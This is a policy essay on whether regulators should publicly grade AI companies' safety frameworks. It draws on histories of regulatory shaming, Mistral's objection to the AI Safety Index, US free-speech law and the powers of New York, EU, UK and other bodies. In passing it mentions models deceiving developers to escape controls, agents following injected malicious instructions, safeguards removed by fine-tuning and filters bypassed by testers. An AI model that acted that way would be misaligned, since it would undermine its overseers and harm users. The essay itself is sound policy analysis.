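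### The cranberry warning of 1959

On 9 November 1959, less than three weeks before Thanksgiving, the US health secretary, Arthur Flemming, announced at a press conference that some cranberries from Washington and Oregon contained traces of aminotriazole, a weed killer that had caused cancer in laboratory rats. He urged people not to buy cranberries from those two states. He had no evidence against cranberries from anywhere else, but he would not say they were safe. When a reporter asked, he said he would not eat any that Thanksgiving.

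Most of the crop came from other states and was uncontaminated, but supermarket chains cleared their shelves, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cranberry Bog* (1959). John Decas, whose family sold cranberries in Massachusetts, recalls in *The Great Cranberry Crash of 1959* (Ma and Vanek Smith, 2019) that customers cancelled 40 trailer loads within an hour. By mid-November, sales were down from a year earlier by 63% for fresh cranberries and 73% for canned ones, Becky Little writes for History.com.

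The government tested the crop, cleared 33.6 million pounds and seized a little over 300,000 pounds, less than 1% of what it had tested. But Americans bought cranberries mainly for the holidays, and at the end of December the industry still had a surplus worth about $21.5 million. The government later paid 1,215 growers about $8.5 million in compensation.

Flemming was right that some cranberries were contaminated, and *Cranberry scare of 1959* explains that a law passed the year before banned food additives that caused cancer, with no exception for small doses. However, a chemical company scientist who had worked on the rat experiments said a person would have to eat 15,000 pounds of contaminated berries a day for years to come to harm. Gellhorn argues that the agency could have seized the bad batches, especially since the industry was cooperating. Flemming's main mistake was to cast doubt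 on growers whom nobody had reason to suspect. A regulator of AI companies could make a similar mistake if it criticised a company's biology tests and let customers conclude that all its products were unsafe.

### Punishment without a hearing

A correction may come too late to help the company. In October 1971 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that some of Stokely-Van Camp's green beans might cause botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning. The FDA withdrew the warning three days later, after learning that antibiotics had caused a sick boy's positive test. The company said the mistake had cost it millions of dollars.

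Officials who suspect a poison may have to choose between acting quickly and being sure. A yearly assessment of safety documents is less urgent, so assessors have time to check their findings with the companies. Gellhorn thought most objections to official publicity disappeared if the agency held a hearing first.

A harder objection is that agencies use publicity where they would lose in court. In September 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it had asked the Justice Department to take legal action against 35 companies for polluting rivers and harbours. Its chief lawyer told reporters that many or all of the companies might face criminal charges. According to Gellhorn, the agency had little evidence for most of its accusations. The Justice Department took no action in 30 of the cases and brought criminal charges in only three.

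The same month, the Cost of Living Council, which ran President Nixon's price controls, used publicity to enforce his non-binding request that companies not raise their dividends. The council publicly summoned the heads of six companies that seemed to have ignored the request, although two of the companies had not raised their dividends. Within days, all six had agreed to comply.

A non-binding report on AI companies is also meant to make them do things that no law requires. Whether this is legitimate depends partly on who authorised it. If a legislature has told a regulator to publish comparisons, companies can expect those comparisons to put some pressure on them. The regulator has a much weaker case if it gave itself the power to publish them.

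### Yadin's three justifications

Yadin defends regulatory shaming on economic, democratic and liberal grounds.

The economic argument for publicity is that it costs an agency very little, whereas a fine may require an investigation, hearings and a long court case. It also gives regulators a mild penalty to try before harsher ones. But some of the saving comes from skipping the procedures that catch mistakes, and other people may bear the cost, as they did after Flemming's press conference, which cost his own department little.

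Yadin accepts that shaming can do too much damage, because an agency cannot control how strongly people react. In 1971 the FDA recalled all the products of a small soup company, Bon Vivant, after one of its soups killed a man. The company filed for bankruptcy within a month, although investigators eventually found only five contaminated cans. The FDA had good reason to act, since the company's records were too poor to show which cans were safe. A large company might have survived the recall. Likewise, a failing grade that does Google little harm could stop a start-up from raising money.

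According to the democratic argument, the agency supplies information and the public decides whether a company deserves to suffer for what it did. But the public's reaction may not match the danger. Gellhorn found that Americans reacted strongly to warnings about food but largely ignored warnings about defective cars, even though the cars usually did more harm.

Yadin also recommends shaming for agencies that cannot persuade Congress to give them the power to punish. Gellhorn sees this as a way around the legislature. The objection is stronger when legislators have considered a power and refused it, because the agency is then overruling elected representatives, than when they have not yet dealt with a new technology.

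The liberal argument is that shaming a person is cruel because it attacks their dignity, whereas a corporation has no feelings and can lose only money and prestige. Executives do have feelings, however, and Yadin concedes that this objection "has some merit", particularly when the public identifies a company with its chief executive. The reply is that people who choose to do business through a company should accept some damage to their reputation as part of doing so.

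That answer is fair for Elon Musk, whom many readers will blame if xAI fails, but less fair for a safety manager who wrote a weak policy because the company would not pay for a better one. The evidence from Wisconsin also counts against the argument, because professional pride may have been one reason hospital managers there acted on the public report. If so, ratings work partly by making individual managers uncomfortable. A regulator can criticise decisions without naming anyone, but some managers may still feel ashamed.

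### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, told Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral releases its models' weights, so customers can download and modify the models and add their own safety controls. The company also argued that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on those companies' power.

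One indicator in the index does count against open models. It measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training on new data). A company that keeps its weights private can refuse to run such training or screen the data. Once the weights are public, the company has far less control. But the danger is real, because criminals can also download the model, and the company cannot take it back.

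This indicator accounts for little of Mistral's result. It is one of nine in the "current harms" area, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. Even without that area, Mistral's average would have been at most about 0.40, which is still an F. Two other makers of open models, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, each received a C- for current harms and finished above xAI overall.

The Future of Life Institute criticised Mistral mainly for having no published safety framework, for weak results on safety benchmarks, and for leaders who play down severe risks. Mistral could publish a framework without changing how it releases its models, and it could have answered the institute's survey. In a story by the news agency AFP, published by NDTV, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times". Releasing a model's weights also doesn't make a company open about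 everything else. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it keeps its training data and methods private.

Mistral has a better argument about the graders' assumptions. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. A company that thinks these risks are exaggerated will do badly on existential safety, which makes up a sixth of the score, even if it handles ordinary risks well.

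A regulator could reduce the problem by asking every company for the same result but accepting different evidence. For a closed model, the company might show that it blocks harmful fine-tuning. For an open model, it might show that it tried to remove the safeguards before release and that the altered model still could not help with a serious attack. If the altered model could help, the company should get a low score, whatever the benefits of openness.

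### Secrets in safety documents

Safety documents can contain information that would help an attacker. If a regulator explains exactly how its testers got past a model's biology filter, other people can try the same method. Documents may also describe tests that took years to develop and competitors would like to copy. But companies can abuse secrecy by describing embarrassing test results as commercially sensitive.

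Grading companies only on public information leaves important gaps. The Future of Life Institute cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A regulator with access to private records could assess this, but readers could not check its evidence. The regulator could still publish its conclusions, for example that testers got past a company's filter in less than a day, and tell only the company how they did it.

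Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain while applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, except where EU trade secrets law allows disclosure, for example to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. They must also protect public and national security. The article does not stop an official from criticising a framework that a company has already published. A grade based on private records needs more care, because a low security mark alone could help attackers choose which company to target.

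### Governments with an interest in the result

A government may be a company's customer or opponent as well as its assessor. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, to allow unrestricted use of its model. In June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security. A similar restriction later applied to an OpenAI model, so the dispute with Anthropic may not explain the order. But if the government had given Anthropic a low safety grade that month, readers would have struggled to tell whether the grade reflected the company's safety practices or the dispute.

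A government can also judge a company too generously. A defence ministry that relies on the company's models will not want other officials to call them unsafe.

Elections also tempt officials to criticise companies for show. In 1972 the Cost of Living Council had no power to refuse the price increases that American car makers wanted, but letting them through without objection would have looked bad in an election year. According to Gellhorn, the council issued critical press releases to show its zeal and then gave in.

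### When US law treats pressure as coercion

The US Supreme Court distinguished persuasion from coercion in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had encouraged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the NRA, a gun-rights group. The NRA said she had also privately offered to be lenient with the insurance market Lloyd's over unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups.

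The court ruled unanimously that the NRA had plausibly alleged a violation of its First Amendment right to free speech. It did not decide whether the allegations were true (The Regulatory Review, *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case*, 2024). The court said that an official may criticise an opinion forcefully but may not use state power "to punish or suppress disfavored expression" (quoted in JURIST, *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling*, 2024). A lower court dismissed the lawsuit in 2025 because Vullo had immunity, but the Supreme Court's rule still stands.

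An official's pressure can be unlawful even if the official has no formal power to punish. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, the US Supreme Court ruled against a state commission that blacklisted books, even though the commission could not impose legal penalties itself (Rieders Travis, *Constitutional Law-Second Amendment-Right to Bear Arms-Blacklisting of NRA*). Courts consider an official's wording and authority, whether the listener understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

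A report that calls a company's tests weak is therefore ordinary persuasion. An official who hinted that the company would face inspections unless it stopped lobbying against a bill could cross into coercion. American regulators should be careful about copying the AI Safety Index, which considers companies' lobbying and whether they endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. A campaign group can grade political opinions, but a regulator that does so may appear to be punishing speech.

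The First Amendment offers little help to a company whose only complaint is that its grade is wrong. Suing on other grounds may also fail. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal court held in 2012 that it could not review a press release from the US financial markets regulator. Companies therefore depend largely on the regulator's own procedures.

### Safeguards and what they cost

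The conference, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, used Gellhorn's research in its recommendations, *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973). It told agencies to publish their rules on publicity, avoid disparaging language, and give companies advance notice and time to prepare a response where possible. These safeguards suit a report on AI companies, but each has a drawback.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Main cost |
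|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Officials choosing standards to fit a verdict | Companies write their documents to match the checklist |
| Draft sent to the company | Factual errors | Weeks of delay, leaks and lobbying |
| Company's reply printed beside the grade | A one-sided account | Space for public relations, unless the regulator limits its length |
| Prompt correction of errors | Lasting damage from a mistake | Staff time and some embarrassment |
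| Graders independent of ministers | Political rewards and punishments | Voters have less control over bad graders |
| Redaction with stated reasons | Leaks of trade secrets and attack methods | Readers cannot check all the evidence |

Sending companies a draft can introduce bias. Suppose assessors give 780 scores, as SaferAI did, and get 40 of them wrong, 20 too low and 20 too high. The companies will complain about the 20 low scores and keep quiet about the high ones. After the corrections, only 20 errors will remain, but all of them will favour the companies. The regulator can limit this bias by rechecking a random sample of the undisputed scores.

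Independent graders need fixed terms and a budget that a minister cannot cut after an unwelcome result. They should also declare any financial ties to the companies. Choosing only people with no connection to the industry would avoid some conflicts of interest but could exclude many of those who understand the tests best.

The conference recommended that an agency issue a correction in the same way as the original criticism, or as nearly as it can. For an online report, the regulator can change the grade, explain the error at the top of the page, and send the correction to every journalist who received the original. But it cannot make journalists publish the correction or bring back customers who have already signed with a competitor.

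## Which public bodies could publish assessments of AI companies

Several public bodies already collect AI companies' safety documents, test their models or publish their answers to questions. As of early December 2026, none of them appears to have scored several companies' frameworks on the same criteria and published the results. Some lack the evidence or are not free to name companies, while others could do it but have not been instructed to compare companies.

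| Body | What it may see | May it name companies? | Does it compare them? | Independence | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI office | Published frameworks, incident reports, confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, except in incident data | The law neither requires nor forbids it | Part of a state department; developers pay its costs | Yearly from 2028 |
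| California's Office of Emergency Services | Much the same | Not in its yearly report | No | Part of the governor's administration | Yearly from 2027 |
| EU AI Office | Documents, models and source code, on request | Yes, within confidentiality rules | No duty to | Part of the European Commission | No fixed schedule for judging companies |
| Japan's government | What companies provide when asked | Yes, according to news reports | No | Ministers are in charge | Case by case |
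| UK AI Security Institute | Models and information that companies share voluntarily | Yes | Sometimes, but models only | Part of a ministry | Irregularly |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Public models, and others that companies share voluntarily | Yes | Sometimes, but models only | Part of the Commerce Department | Irregularly |
| OECD | Answers that companies choose to give | Yes | Same questions for all, but no scores | Run by its member governments | Companies can update their answers yearly |

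### What New York's law allows

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same large developers as California's SB 53 and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to carry out the law. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

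The final text of New York's RAISE Act does not require the new office to evaluate how safe developers are. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, Government Technology reported that the office would assess large developers and issue reports annually. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that an amendment Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 settled the text. In the version printed by the New York State Senate (2026), the state "assesses" developers only by charging them shares of the office's costs.

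The clause on the annual report lists four things that it must include:

- anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents
- any information that the office "deems relevant to frontier model safety"
- recommended changes to the law, if there are any
- other developments relevant to the law's purposes

The duty to anonymise applies only to the first item. Under the second, the office could publish a table that names every large developer and shows whether each says which test result would stop a release. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a company's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but a judgement of a framework already on a company's website should rarely do so.

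The law is less clear about whether the public will see the report. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes it as public, and New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, which announced the first version of the law, says the office will publish it. The final text requires the office only to produce the report and send it to the governor and leading legislators. It expressly requires the office to publish only a list of registered large developers. However, the law exempts only incident reports and assessments of internal use from public-records requests, so a journalist could probably obtain the annual report even if the office did not post it.

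The law also makes frameworks easier to compare, because every large developer must describe in detail how it handles the same ten subjects. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risks of a developer using its own models internally. An assessor could use these subjects as a first set of criteria, and a company would struggle to argue that they are irrelevant to its business.

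### What the office will know

DIGIT will receive some information that no non-profit has. Large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says the department's guidance makes these summaries due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless a company agrees another reasonable schedule with the office. The AI Safety Index panel had criticised the whole industry for neglecting internal use.

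The office must restrict these summaries to authorised staff, so it cannot publish them. It could use them to decide what to ask a company, but readers could not check a grade that depended on them. A first comparison should therefore use only published documents.

Incident reports will probably be of little help. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the definition is so narrow that a serious break-in may not qualify if nobody is hurt. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. The deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

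The RAISE Act gives the office no express power to inspect a company, test its models or interview its staff. But the office can write regulations, and the law lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would serve safety and transparency. It could, for example, propose that companies publish the date and length of each test they promise in their frameworks.

### Who would do the work

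The office is still small. In September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Other staff in the department were already working on the law, and WRFA reported that more full-time employees would follow.

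On 10 November Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which is public. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* says that 80 researchers will independently test AI systems for safety and security. The centre will also work with DIGIT to review the frameworks that companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. This considerably limits tests of unreleased models but hardly affects a comparison of frameworks.

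DIGIT is not very independent of the governor, who appoints the head of the department. A governor who wanted to attract an AI company to the state would have more influence over the office than the company itself would. The office's dependence on developers' money is a smaller problem, because the department sets each company's share and a company that dislikes its grade cannot lawfully withhold payment. The office can impose a penalty equal to what a company owes. The scores could be somewhat more independent if academics at Binghamton and other universities decided them and the office only published them.

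Enforcement is mostly the job of the attorney general, Letitia James, who announced a new AI unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The unit can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, a company breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework, so an assessor who found evidence of this would help build a case. Companies may therefore answer questions more guardedly. As with the OSHA press releases, some of a New York report's effect would come from the threat of a fine.

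### California and Illinois

California will report a year earlier than New York but disclose less. From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to send the governor and legislature a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents. The attorney general must report on whistleblowers' complaints in the same way. The legislature also set up a confidential channel for companies' summaries of risks from internal use, much like New York's.

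California's clause has no equivalent to New York's provision for "any information" the office considers relevant. California officials can still criticise a company by name elsewhere, as the attorney general did in his lawsuit against OpenAI. But the yearly report is the only regular official account of the industry's safety that SB 53 requires from the emergency office, and it will not name any companies.

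The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, relies on auditors. From 2028, large developers must hire independent auditors every year to check their compliance, and must publish a summary with sensitive details removed, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The full results of a good audit would show whether a company did what it promised.

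The audits will not compare companies with one another. Each company chooses its own auditor, and two auditors may describe the same failure differently. An auditor checking compliance with a weak framework can also honestly report that the company complied. But the summaries will be public, so New York could publish them next to its own scores. Readers would then see, for instance, that a company had kept its commitments but that those commitments were weak.

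### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal access to companies' evidence. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can do this to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole, or when the documents are not enough to determine whether a company complies.

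Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act contains much less about publication. It requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, but not to grade their developers. The Commission could judge published frameworks without breaching its duty of confidentiality. A more practical obstacle is that the same officials may later have to decide whether to fine a company. If they had already given it a low grade in public, its lawyers would argue that they had prejudged the case. Many leading developers are also American, so some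 readers would suspect that a low grade reflected trade policy more than safety.

The Commission could avoid part of this problem by asking its scientific panel of independent experts to score the frameworks. The panel advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models, but the Act does not assign the panel to compare companies either.

### Japan's power to name companies

Japan comes closer to relying on reputation alone. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no fines. Under Article 16, the government must analyse cases in which the improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and respond with guidance, advice, information or "other necessary measures". Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the law sets no penalty for refusing.

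The law does not explicitly give officials the power to name companies, although news reports often describe naming as its main sanction. To name a company, officials have to rely on the general wording of Article 16. According to news reports, the government first used the law in January 2026, in response to sexual deepfakes that people had made with Grok, the chatbot on X.

That case shows how naming a company works when the harm is visible. The public could see what the chatbot had produced and needed no expert to explain why it was wrong. It is harder to get angry about a framework that never defines its thresholds. The Japanese approach also deals with one company after something has gone wrong, so other companies get no scores to compare or improve. But Article 16 covers general research into how companies develop and use AI, so Japan's ministers could probably order a comparison without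 new legislation. With no fines involved, it would be easier to tell whether the comparison itself changed companies' behaviour.

### The testing institutes

The British and American governments both publish the results of tests on named models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no law requires companies to give it access to their models.

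On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of a test on its hardest simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never had. The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start. AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity.

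AISI had therefore checked a judgement that OpenAI made under its own framework, which an assessor who reads only documents cannot do. Had OpenAI rated the models lower, the same test would have embarrassed the company. However, AISI depends on companies' goodwill for early access to their models, and a developer that received a humiliating grade might be less willing to share its next one. A regulator that uses only published documents does not face this problem, which is a good reason to have separate bodies for testing models and grading companies.

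In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions they should have ignored.

The difference was large and the subject was important, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance and a warning against relying on foreign AI. CAISI's tests may have been fair, but readers in Beijing or Brussels would have reason to doubt that the Commerce Department would be as blunt about an American company. An official comparison has to publish embarrassing results about domestic companies too if it is to be credible.

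American testing has since become more secretive. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit models for voluntary review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. It also told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what the models can do (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these tests, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Secrecy is sensible for a test that shows how to attack a power grid, but it makes the result a confidential rating.

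### The OECD's questionnaire

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a voluntary reporting scheme for the G7's code of conduct on advanced AI. Companies answer the same questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks and who is responsible for managing them. The OECD publishes each company's answers under that company's name. The first set, published in April 2025, came from about twenty organisations, many of them Japanese.

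These answers are close to what a comparative report would need, since readers can compare how two companies answered the same question and the companies have already agreed to publication. But the OECD does not check or score the answers, so readers have to make the comparison themselves. Participation is also voluntary. If the OECD began to grade companies, those that expected low marks would have the most reason to leave. Its member countries, several of which have AI companies, would also have to agree to the change.

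### The White House accord and evaluators inside companies

In late September 2026 Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The Associated Press's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) says it largely lets the companies police themselves. Deadlines have since been added to the accord. In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

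These dates are awkward because the companies will choose their auditors before they know what the auditors have to check. If the standards turn out to be specific, six audits against the same standard could support a good comparison. Someone would still have to publish the results side by side, and a government that has called fears about AI a "hoax" seems unlikely to do it.

Outside evaluators working inside a company can see much more than an assessor who reads documents. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

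OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, since a finding about a model's tests is most useful before customers have adopted the model.

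Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks. Their access is similar, but a bank examiner reports to an authority the bank did not choose, whereas METR has access because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to it. METR is the only evaluator named by both companies, so it could in principle compare them on the same questions. A fair comparison would require the same access at each company, and the two agreements differ. The comparison would also leave out the other ten companies with frameworks, some of which probably need the attention more.

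Independent evaluators could still make an official comparison much better. A regulator might credit a company for a test only if an independent evaluator had confirmed it took place. Anthropic and OpenAI could then cite METR's published findings, and their competitors would have a reason to invite evaluators too.

### The smallest change that would be enough

New York needs the least change, because its existing law already allows DIGIT to compare named companies' frameworks in its first report and post that report online. The legislature's stated reasons for the law would support this, since they include recognising leading safety practices and advancing competition and public trust.

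The department also has experience publishing comparisons of companies. Every year it ranks named car insurers by the number of complaints it has upheld against them, relative to their size. Judging a company's account of how it would prevent a catastrophe takes more expertise than counting complaints, so the Bank of England's reports on how banks would fail are a better model for that part of the work.

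Relying on the law's current wording has two weaknesses. A company with a bad grade could argue that the legislature asked for information, not a ranking, and that officials had given themselves the power to shame it. A later department head could also drop the comparison without explanation, so a company that improved could not count on getting credit the following year.

One sentence added to the law would deal with both by requiring the office to assess every large developer's published framework in its annual report, by name and on criteria announced in advance, and to post the report on its website. This would require no new access to companies, no new penalty and no change to the protection of secrets. Developers already pay the office's costs. The office can propose the amendment itself, because its job includes recommending changes to the law, and it can do so before its first report.

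If the legislature acted in the first half of 2027, DIGIT could consult on the criteria over the summer and ask the Binghamton centre to score the frameworks in the autumn. Companies could correct errors in November, and the first comparison could appear in January 2028, when the law first requires a report. The office should also include well-known developers that fall below the law's revenue threshold or have published no framework. The sentence would not require this, but the existing clause on relevant information would allow it.

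The federal government might try to stop this. A presidential order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and a White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. A draft bill that Lau and colleagues describe would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. The three main proposals in Congress in early December would all leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none has passed.

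A comparison of published documents should be easier to defend in court than most of the RAISE Act, because it does not require a company to do anything. But the same Act creates the office and lets it collect fees, so if a court struck down the whole law, New York would have no office to write the report and no fees to fund it.
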